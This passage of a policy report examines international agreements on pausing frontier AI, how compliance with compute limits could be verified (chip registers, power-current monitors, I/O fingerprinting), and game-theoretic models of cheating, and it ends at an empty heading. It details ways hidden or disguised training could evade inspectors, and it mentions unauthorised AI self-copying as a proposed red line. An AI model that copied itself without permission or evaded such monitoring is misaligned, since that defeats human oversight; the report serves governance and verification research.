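This panel is the closest existing thing to a body that could judge whether there is "broad scientific consensus" on the safety of superintelligence, a condition that the Statement on Superintelligence sets but does not define. The panel could poll experts and publish how far they agree, but the General Assembly would have to ask it to do so, and developers might not accept the answer. Bengio has signed calls to stop, so a finding against the companies would draw complaints that a campaigner had helped write it.

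The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. GDN Online reported that its purpose was to discuss how countries might set rules, not to negotiate a treaty. The meeting dealt only with civilian AI, although Guterres told delegates that "the same models and chips have moved onto the battlefield". If governments agreed to pause only civilian AI, military laboratories could carry on, and some developers might move their work there.

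Guterres also proposed an AI Child Safety Pledge in Geneva. Under it, no company would release a system that children can reach without child-specific safety tests and independent oversight. Companies would also have to stop their systems from generating sexual images of children, and to connect a child in distress with a real person. The testing rule would require companies to show that a product is safe before releasing it, which is what supporters of a halt want for superintelligence. Read strictly, the rule could cover most popular chatbots, since children can reach nearly all of them. But the pledge is voluntary, and companies could still train any system they liked.

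His other proposals in Geneva addressed complaints from people more concerned with AI's present effects and who benefits from it. He asked companies to run every data centre on renewable energy by 2030 and to publish the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems, a concern of The Elders. He also planned a fund for skills, data and computing power in poorer countries, and more than 20 states had nominated centres for a network to share expertise.

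### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

A separate series of summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. The United States and China both signed the declaration adopted there, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The governments agreed to identify risks together and base their own policies on the evidence, but they did not limit what companies could develop. UNRIC's *Secretary-General* reports that Guterres, who attended, wanted AI governance to rest on the UN Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights.

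The next summit, held in Seoul in May 2024, produced the closest thing to a conditional halt in any of these texts. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu (now Z.ai), promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy the model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Each company would set its own limit and judge for itself whether a model exceeded it, so a company that set its limit very high could keep the promise without ever slowing down. No government gained the power to object.

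Later summits drew more governments and paid less attention to catastrophic risk. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI in Paris in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused. The New Delhi summit of February 2026 was the first in the global South and concentrated on spreading AI's benefits. The change was reasonable, because most countries had taken no part in writing the early texts. But the last statement on catastrophic AI risk that both the United States and China signed at these summits dates from 2023.

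The summits left behind AI safety institutes, which several governments set up to test models and which now cooperate in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The institutes can compare test methods and publish results, but they depend on national law or the companies' goodwill for access to models. China is not a member of the network.

### What governments did after the summer of 2026

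The security incidents of July and August 2026 prompted many official statements. On 14 September, news outlets reported that the UN had called for "urgent action" on AI. Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026) attributes the call to a letter from Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, warning countries and frontier companies of "unprecedented risks". Türk's office can investigate and publicise abuses, but neither the Security Council nor the General Assembly had voted on the letter, and it created no duties for anyone.

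The General Assembly opened its annual debate the following week. Guterres, the head of the UN, used his farewell address to call for the "responsible pacing" of AI, a term taken from the AI companies' appeal. President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Alexander Stubb of Finland pressed for stronger controls, Aguirre reports, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, briefed the Security Council. They wanted countries to cooperate on common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents.

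By 22 September, 21 countries and the European Commission had backed Finland and Norway's "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The leaders wanted to explore a new international institution and wanted companies to adopt "mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation", according to the text on the Finnish president's website. If governments wrote that into law, a developer would have to wait for test results before releasing a model. It could still train the model and use it internally before then, and the summer's incidents began during internal use.

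In the United States that month, by contrast, Trump brought together several technology executives, who signed an agreement based mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

#### The Paris Call

Macron hosted the next large meeting on 9 November, with about 50 participants, many by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a single document containing commitments from both governments and companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups as signatories, and noted that the statement was still open. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated a day later,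 added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted the Japanese developer Sakana AI without explanation.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the French company Mistral appear on both lists. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that China, the United States, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The absence of Google and Meta is a serious gap, because a slowdown that left them out would reward them for not signing.

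Developers committed to build mechanisms for shutting down models under their control "including during training and internal use", and gave pauses as an example. The Council of Europe's convention mostly does not cover training or internal use. A company that kept the developers' commitment would be able to pause a training run, which is the kind of tool the July "Pacing the Frontier" statement called for. But the signatories to the commitment did not agree on any event that would oblige a company to use it.

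They also promised to share information about serious incidents, develop common methods for evaluating models and publish non-sensitive findings. Governments agreed to offer employees a confidential way to raise concerns. These measures would help monitor any future pause, because inspectors would need common tests and insiders who feel safe talking to them.

The commitments have no deadlines, and the signatories set no common limit on risk. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them plenty of room to refuse. The French safety group CeSIA, one of the organisers of the red lines campaign, thought the declaration was too weak. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas where results are urgent, as does the Dutch version, but the Canadian version omits the word. No version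 describes how verification would work.

#### Guterres's request for a framework

Speaking in Barbados on 23 November at the close of a special summit on AI safety, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework within a year for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, testing and basic oversight requirements, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted them to share reports of serious incidents and near misses, much as airlines and regulators do when planes almost collide.

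Guterres gave more detail to the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted "common baselines for frontier AI systems", common ways to evaluate and verify risks, and accountability for the companies that build these systems. He left open whether the framework would be a treaty, and unlike his September address, these proposals did not set a pace for development. Separately, he repeated his call for countries to start negotiating a binding agreement on lethal autonomous weapons and insisted that only humans should decide to use nuclear arms.

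Guterres's timetable is ambitious, and he will not be in office to defend it because his term ends on 31 December. The second Global Dialogue meets in New York in May 2027, about halfway through the year he allowed. Governments could use the meeting to negotiate, but the first Dialogue produced general areas of agreement and no draft rules.

Any framework will also need to offer something to countries that do not build frontier AI. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, insisted that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants proposed shared regional pools of chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. These pools could be compatible with a limit on the largest training runs, but they could conflict with the chip controls in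 MIRI's draft treaty.

#### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an international agreement on AI. It had already signalled after the Paris meeting that it wanted to take international AI standards to the group, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the proposed agreement a "Manchester Compact" in a speech on 30 November, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction, and he wants countries to agree that people must always stay in control.

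The G20 has an advantage over the Paris meeting because the United States and China both belong to it, but it has no power to make law. Its members issue declarations by consensus, so either country could weaken or block the text. The most plausible result is a non-binding agreement that covers frontier AI in more detail than the principles the G20 endorsed in 2019. Burnham has not proposed that companies stop or slow down while countries negotiate.

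### The agreements and the calls compared

Each row of the table describes a text or proposal as it stood in early December 2026. MIRI's draft treaty represents the calls for a halt because it is the only one with detailed terms.

| Agreement or call | Legally binding? | Must development wait? | Military use covered? | Who verifies? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO Recommendation | No | No | Only through general principles | States report on themselves | No penalty |
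| OECD Principles | No | No | No specific rules | The OECD reviews national policies | No penalty |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, once in force | No, though parties must consider moratoriums on some uses | No | National oversight bodies; states report to a joint conference | Remedies in national law; talks between states |
| UN panel and Dialogue | No | No | No | Nobody; the panel reviews research | Not applicable |
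| Summit declarations and Seoul commitments | No | Only if a company finds that it cannot meet its own risk limit | No specific rules | Mostly the companies themselves | Bad publicity |
| Paris Call | No | No, though developers must be able to pause | Not addressed | National authorities and outside evaluators | Not specified |
| Guterres's framework (proposed) | Undecided | No condition proposed | Separate treaty on autonomous weapons | Independent oversight, not yet designed | Not specified |
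| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Probably not | No condition proposed | Not specified | Independent checks, not yet designed | Not specified |
| **Call:** halt | Yes | Yes, with no end date | Yes, through limits on all large training runs | International inspectors | Sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, force |
| **Call:** joint pacing | Through national laws and agreements between states | It would slow down; no trigger agreed | Not settled | Evaluators inside companies | Not settled |
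| **Call:** ethical principles first | Varies | Deployment would, in Jain's version only | The Elders and Leo want limits | New or stronger institutions | Remedies for people harmed, in Leo's version |
| **Call:** red lines | Yes | Only for forbidden systems, unless developers must first prove safety | Yes, in several examples | A new technical body and national regulators | Penalties in national law |

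Existing international agreements cover in some detail how AI should behave once people use it, but very little about whether anyone should build a more capable system. Where an agreement does impose a duty, a state or company that ignores it will usually face only criticism.

Suppose a company in Norway, a country that has signed almost every agreement available to it, decided to train a model with ten times the compute of any before it. Norway's government would be expected to assess the ethical impact under UNESCO's Recommendation and to encourage good risk management under the OECD's principles. The Council of Europe's convention would not bind Norway yet and would exempt most of the project if it did. If the company had signed the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call, it would have promised to set its own risk limit and to be able to shut the model down. Nobody outside Norway could order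 the company to wait. If it wanted to sell the model in the EU, the AI Act would impose binding duties, including notifying the European Commission, but the Act is the law of one bloc and does not require permission to train.

### How much of each demand is already met

People who want shared ethical principles already have most of what they asked for, at least on paper. UNESCO's text covers dignity, fairness, privacy and responsibility, and far more countries accept it than are likely to ratify an AI treaty. Jain's charter would repeat much of it. Leo and The Elders are further from their goal because they want institutions with the power to protect people. The convention's duty to provide remedies would partly meet that demand in countries that ratify it.

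Existing agreements cover only a few of the red lines that supporters propose. UNESCO has rejected social scoring, and the US and Chinese presidents have agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both are political commitments that no outside body can enforce. No international rule covers the proposed limits on what AI systems themselves may do, such as a ban on copying themselves without permission. The Seoul commitments come closest, but they let each of the sixteen companies set its own limits.

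The campaign for joint pacing has made the fastest progress. Within four months of the July statement, several governments and companies had promised to share incident reports, develop common tests and make it possible to stop a training run. If the signatories keep those promises, they will have put in place some of what a slowdown requires. They still haven't agreed on how fast development should go or what event would trigger the slowdown, and Google, Meta and China aren't taking part.

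Existing international agreements offer almost no support for a halt. No government has accepted an international duty to delay the development of superintelligence, and none of the proposals for 2027 includes one. Supporters can point to the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks are too high, but a company decides whether that promise applies. They can also point to the moratorium clause in the convention, but it deals with the use of AI rather than its development. A halt would therefore require a new kind of commitment from states, not a stricter version of an existing one.

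### Whether these bodies could do the rest

Some of the missing work would need only a new request from governments, not a treaty. The UN panel could report each year on how far scientists agree about controlling advanced AI. The network of testing institutes could write a standard test for dangerous capabilities, if it brought in Chinese experts. The Global Dialogue could debate red lines with nearly every country present. Opponents of a pause could support much of this work.

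The Council of Europe's AI convention is poorly suited to a pause. Its parties would have to amend it to cover research and development, and an amendment takes effect only after every party has accepted it. China took no part in drafting the convention, so it could join only after the convention enters into force, and only if all the existing parties agreed to invite it. The convention was written to protect people from harmful uses of AI, so supervising data centres would also require a very different staff.

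UNESCO and the OECD have expertise in ethics and economic policy, not security inspections. The Security Council can adopt decisions that bind every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto them. A majority of the General Assembly could set up an agency without their consent. The leaders behind the Finnish and Norwegian call seem to have this route in mind when they ask states to explore a new institution. But the Assembly cannot make a country admit inspectors, so an agency with real access would need a treaty ratified by the countries with frontier developers.

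The panel gives some idea of how long it takes to set up even a modest international body. It has no authority over anyone, yet its first report came nearly two years after the Global Digital Compact. The International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for many proposals, took longer. President Dwight Eisenhower suggested it in December 1953, and its statute took effect in July 1957. Large numbers of states agreed to put all their nuclear material under its inspection only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968.

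## Could anyone check that development had stopped?

Governments have little reason to join a pause unless they can check that their rivals have stopped too, so every proposal for a binding agreement depends on some form of verification. Scher and colleagues built their draft treaty around verification because they assume the parties will not trust each other.

Most plans for verification focus on chips. AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, but those are easy to copy and move. Chips are physical objects that an inspector can count, and very few companies can make them. As Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all of the most advanced chips, three firms make the memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the chips' finest patterns.

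*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) is the broadest survey of the options. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres, only a small fraction of them hold AI chips, and developers are learning to train one model across several sites.

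### What an inspector can measure

Suppose a company has 1,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and runs them for 30 days at 40% of their maximum speed. The total is

1,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10^24 operations

which is just over the limit for new training in MIRI's draft treaty.

An inspector can count the chips and check their serial numbers. The manufacturer's specifications give their maximum speed, though this depends on how precisely the chips do arithmetic. An electricity meter shows how long they ran. But the inspector has to infer the 40% from power readings or the company's own logs, and an error there changes the answer, since at 20% the same chips would have stayed well below the limit.

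It is even harder to establish what the chips were used for. Chips perform operations both when training a new model and when answering customers' questions with an old one, so even an inspector who knew every number in the calculation could tell only that the company had been able to break the rules, not whether it had.

Scher and Thiergart suggest that the company list every job its chips have done, and that inspectors confirm enough of the list to show that the unconfirmed computing time could not add up to a violation. If inspectors confirmed 95% of the work in this example, the other 5% would be about 5 × 10^22 operations a month, and the company would need about 19 months to reach the limit. But 20 such companies working together could reach it in one month, so inspectors would have to add up the unconfirmed time across all sites.

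A higher limit would be much easier to check. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare prohibit training only above 10^27 operations, which these 1,000 chips would need about 80 years to perform. But a limit that high would also let developers legally build much stronger models.

### Ways of checking

Inspectors would need several kinds of check, because each leaves gaps that another can partly fill.

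| Check | What it detects | What it misses | How intrusive it is | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations and chip counts | Chips missing from a declared site | Chips that nobody declared | Moderately: owners reveal what they have and where | Possible within a year |
| Data-centre inspection | Chips that someone has added, removed or altered | What the chips are computing | Very: foreign inspectors enter the building | Possible now |
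| Monitoring of chip use | Forbidden training on known chips | Work on unknown chips, and some disguised work | From slightly, with outside sensors, to extremely, with access to code | Mostly needs years of development |
| Intelligence gathering | Large undeclared sites | Small or well-hidden sites | Needs little or no consent from the country being watched | In use now |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false declarations | Projects with few or very loyal staff | Slightly for companies, more for the people questioned | Possible now |

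A register of chips would work best for new ones, which come from fewer than 20 factories. Millions of older chips are already in use, and no government has tracked them centrally. Chips could eventually report their own location by answering signals from servers around the world. Scher and Thiergart expect this to take two to four years, partly because each chip's secret key must be secure enough that nobody can copy it to fake the chip's position. A simpler idea is for a regulator to ask an owner to send back particular chips at short notice, which shows whether the owner still has them. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates this idea as highly effective, though new.

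*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* also rates on-site inspection as highly effective and video inspection as moderately effective. Visits take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Scher and Thiergart would therefore install cameras to watch the chips between visits, and have both sides monitor everything that passes through the doors.

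Inspectors could check what chips are doing by repeating a sample of the declared jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. This would provide strong evidence but require access to a developer's code and models. Another option is to divide chips into groups of perhaps 128 and allow only slow connections between the groups. The chips could still run models that answer questions in text, but they could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the best options if countries need verification soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never see any code. However, the slow connections would hamper some permitted work, such as generating video.

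A third method puts a small secure computer beside each AI chip, inside a box that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. One version might take up to two years to develop and another year to manufacture and install. Each country would also have to be convinced that the other had not built a secret weakness into the boxes.

Intelligence agencies would have to find whatever governments failed to declare, and large sites are much easier to find than small ones. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusually large for the building. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a recognition program that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that level. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

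The 1,000 chips in the example could therefore break MIRI's limit in a month inside a building that satellites would probably overlook. Sales records help, since researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the rest are traceable too, but that would still leave around a million untraced. Most of those are probably doing ordinary work for small companies, but a government would need to divert only a small fraction of them to break the limit.

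Insiders may offer the best chance of finding a small project. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests copying the US securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Countries could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. These measures cost little, and governments could introduce them before agreeing on anything else.

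### Why a pause gets harder to police

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan argues that a pause can become unstable even if everyone obeys it. The argument depends on breakout time, which here means how long a country that secretly resumed development would need to catch up with its rival's frozen models.

Gan models a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both agree to stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research and keep adding chips. Either can cheat. If the other finds out in time, it restarts its own programme and the race resumes. If it finds out too late, the cheater gains a decisive lead.

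At the start of the pause, the follower's breakout time, the time it would need to catch up with the leader through a secret programme, is 12 months. But compute keeps growing, so a secret programme that starts later begins with the same models and many more chips. After a year of compliance, the follower could catch up in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. By then the gap between the two countries' models has not changed, but the leader has less than half as long to notice cheating and respond.

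A shorter response time calls for more monitoring, and at some point the monitoring costs more than the pause is worth. Gan finds that both countries can be willing to continue only while

w ≥ ξ / m

where w is the time available to respond, in months, ξ is the temptation to cheat, and m is the most monitoring that both countries would pay for, measured in expected detections per month. Gan gives each country a payoff of 3.2 for cheating successfully, 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. The temptation is then

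ξ = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] ≈ 0.383

Pausing together gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing. In Gan's model, each unit of monitoring lowers that payoff by 27, so each country would accept at most 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056 detections a month. Dividing 0.383 by 0.056 gives a minimum response time of about 6.9 months. The follower's breakout time falls below that just before the end of the 19th month, after which the monitoring needed would outweigh the benefit of pausing.

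In this model, monitoring needs only a 32% chance of catching the follower in time to deter cheating at the start, because a country that is caught loses the benefits of the pause. That would do little to reassure a government that thought a single successful breakout could be catastrophic.

Plan A's pause would last five years, about three times as long as Gan's baseline allows. Gan concludes that a pause of that length would depend on cheaper monitoring, faster responses and additional safety commitments. If the follower verifiably matched the leader's safety research, the pause could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would sustain a planned three-year pause until nearly month 32, when a cheat would no longer have time to catch up before the scheduled restart. But a two-month delay in restarting would bring the end forward to month 11, and doubling the cost of monitoring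 would prevent the agreement from starting. None of the cases in the paper shows a pause lasting five years.

Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 19 months is not a forecast. The monitoring cost also leaves out the secrets inspectors might learn, which could worry governments more than the expense. Overtaking a paused rival may not be decisive either, because in Gan's baseline the leader still reaches the most advanced level first once it restarts.

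The general result is more convincing than the date, because it depends mainly on compute continuing to grow during the pause. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would fail in month 11, so slower growth should make it last longer. Countries that wanted a five-year pause would then have good reason to limit chip production as well as training, a remedy that Gan does not explore in detail but that MIRI's draft would allow.

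### The hard cases

Better algorithms weaken almost every check that relies on counting chips. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 1,000 chips for a month today would need about 37 chips for a month in three years. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden sites would fail first. Tracking new chips and watching known ones would hold up better, because inspectors follow each chip individually. However, they would have to watch many more small sites.

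Some of the research behind those algorithms needs very little equipment. According to an analysis that Scher cites, about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from work that used less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. MIRI's draft would let anyone keep 16 such chips without supervision, and Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters that small.

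Scher lists 28 possible checks on research, ranging from interviews to software that screens a company's code for forbidden methods. One of the most useful is reviewing every training run on supervised chips for methods that nobody had published or declared. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on eight chips, but could not use it on a large declared cluster without showing it to inspectors. Researchers also need larger clusters to learn which ideas work at scale, because many that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would by itself cut it to between 1% and 10% of its previous level, but calls this figure speculative.

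Automated research would undermine several of these checks. At present, a secret project needs skilled people, and Scher thinks there are probably tens of thousands worth watching. If AI could do the work, a government would need only chips and a copy of a capable model. There would be few employees for inspectors to interview and few potential whistleblowers. An agreement would be much easier to verify if it were reached before that point.

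At military sites, the main obstacle is access. A government might let foreign inspectors repeat a chatbot company's training run, but it would guard the code of a military AI system as one of its most sensitive secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a possible solution. The site would record digital fingerprints of its computations that revealed nothing about their content. Later, a neutral data centre guarded by both countries would use the fingerprints to confirm that it had received the real data, check the data against the rules and release only the result.

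Existing chips offer a commercial version of this protection, called confidential computing. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for companies' secrets but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. A stronger system would take a few years to build. Countries could instead allow inspections of any site at short notice, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, but no member of that convention has ever requested such an inspection.

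### Checking a principle or a use

Despite these difficulties, whether a data centre has trained a large model is a question of fact. Fairness is partly a question of values, so an inspector would need a detailed definition of it, which ethical principles leave out, before checking whether the centre's models are fair.

A ban on a particular use falls somewhere in between. CSET's *AI Verification* proposes that inspectors examine only the parts of a weapon, such as a drone, that control firing, to confirm that AI could not command them. The rest of the weapon could stay secret. But an army may own thousands of drones and could change their software after the inspectors had left. By comparison, researchers estimate that the world has only about 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts.

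Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* finds that countries could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort, but that there are technical and political barriers to verifying some other AI activities. A limit on very large training runs may therefore be easier to check than promises that sound more modest, such as never using AI for mass surveillance.

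### What engineers have built and tested

The most encouraging laboratory result so far came out in late November. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a sensor around the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded 23 hours of activity. A program trained to recognize the chip's permitted work raised an alarm when it detected anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second samples that contained forbidden training, including training disguised in five different ways. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, typically within three seconds.

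Two earlier tests in 2026 used programs trained on examples of forbidden work. The programs were 97% and 98% accurate under ordinary conditions, but Kimpson notes that their detection rate fell below 50% against some disguises missing from their training examples. Kimpson's method avoids this weakness because it needs no examples of forbidden work, but it does need a genuine recording of the permitted work. If the operator corrupted that recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without any sign of a problem.

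The test also used only one chip and a very small model. The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 1,000 chips would produce about 2,700 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need a way to combine the signals or dismiss most of the alarms automatically.

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) present a design for a device that would fingerprint all the data entering and leaving a data centre, so that inspectors could later demand the originals of a random sample. If a company had falsified one record in every thousand, checking 3,200 records at random would have a 96% chance of exposing it. The device needs no chip that both sides must trust, which removes one of the main obstacles to cooperation. It is still only a design, but they estimate that a small team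 could build a demonstration version in a few months.

The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that repeats declared computations on a rack of H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The startup Lucid Computing is testing several verification methods on a working cluster at a government-funded research institute in Europe. The institute's experts try to defeat the methods, and Lucid does not see the test plan in advance, according to its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid and the institute agreed on publication rules before testing began, and Amodo reports that these cover failures as well as successes. This arrangement should produce better evidence than developers' tests of their own equipment.

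Harack describes a different kind of demonstration, in which Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined ran jointly inspected code on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to each other. This shows that outsiders can check some claims about a model without seeing its secrets, but everyone involved took part willingly.

None of these projects has yet tested whether American inspectors could detect cheating by a Chinese operator with government resources, or whether Chinese inspectors could detect cheating by an American one. The engineers also need to know what to look for, because a system that distinguishes training from ordinary use is different from one that confirms which model a company is running. Amodo is asking governments and companies to decide which claims they most need to verify.

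## Would the leading powers join, and who could enforce the rules?

Inspectors could tell a government that its rival was breaking an agreement, but they could not punish the rival or make either government join. Whether the United States and China would restrain their AI developers depends on what each expects to gain and what it expects the other to do.

### A two-country example

Suppose countries A and B can each choose to restrain their developers or to race. The payoffs in this table are invented. A's payoff comes first, and higher numbers are better.

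| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Now suppose they agree to restrain themselves, and inspectors catch a cheat with probability p. If they do, the other country races too. The cheat gets 1 if caught and 4 if not, so on average it expects

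p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p

Keeping the agreement is worth 3, so cheating is the worse choice once p is more than one third. The other country punishes cheating by racing, so no court or police force has to.

That threshold is low partly because the example ignores the head start a country would gain by cheating for a year before anyone noticed. If getting caught left the cheater with 2 instead of 1, inspectors would have to catch more than half of all cheating. False alarms would also raise the original threshold, to 40% if there were a 10% chance that inspectors would wrongly accuse an honest country and set off a race, because keeping the agreement would then be worth only 2.8. The example also treats each country as a single decision-maker, although companies, armies and voters within it may want different things, and it leaves out other countries that might develop frontier AI.

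Fear of catastrophe changes the payoffs. Suppose that any race, even by one country, carries a 10% chance of a disaster that leaves both countries with −10. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 10 = 2.6, which is less than the 3 from joint restraint, so neither country would want to cheat, even without inspectors. But if B is going to race anyway, A still does better by racing (−0.1) than by holding back (−1), so fear can sustain an agreement without giving either country a reason to hold back first.

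Both governments would also have to fear a disaster. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive to a government that puts the chance of disaster above about 7%. A government that put it at 1% would expect a payoff of 3.86 from racing while the other paused, so inspections would still be needed to deter it. Evidence that persuaded both governments of the danger could therefore help an agreement as much as better monitoring, provided that each knew the other was persuaded.

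### Where the US and Chinese governments stand

Donald Trump has pushed back against slowing AI because he worries that China would gain an advantage, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). An agreement with China could in principle answer this objection to stopping alone. But Trump also opposes international rules as such. *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026) reported that when he met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to stay under human control.

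Xi sounds more cooperative, but he has not offered to slow down either. According to an Al Jazeera report in ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026), both presidents have rebuffed the American technology industry's calls to slow development.

After a summit in Washington in September, the US and China set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that there were no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*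 (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development.

The US and Chinese governments use different names for their dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and wants US government documents to say "super intelligence" instead, so the dialogue is about AI in general. Anyone negotiating a ban on superintelligence with his administration would first have to establish that it did not mean a ban on all AI.

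The most specific result came from Shenzhen. According to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This is broader than the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But in the same interview Bessent said the agreement covered "major" military operations, which might leave out a single drone strike. Nine days later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

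AI is also linked to the two countries' other disputes. Their officials discussed it in September during trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that disputes over AI chips and export controls remain unresolved and that a trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027. A consultant told Ng that farm trade was an easier area in which to show results and build trust. Trump and Xi were expected to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in December. Frequent meetings make an agreement easier to arrange, but if negotiators trade a safety measure for soybean purchases, the next tariff dispute could end it.

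#### What China proposes instead

China wants the United Nations to lead on AI governance. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 supported a UN institution for AI, and in 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. These proposals focus on access, common standards and an equal say for developing countries, and none of them limits how powerful a model anyone may train.

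A country that is behind has good reasons to prefer this agenda. China has many partners at the UN, where America's technical lead counts for less, and a freeze on frontier development could leave that lead in place. China gave a similar reason for staying out of US-Russian nuclear arms talks in 2020, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller. Its support for the UN is good evidence that it would attend AI negotiations, but only weakly suggests that it would let American inspectors into its data centres.

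#### What the new Congress could change

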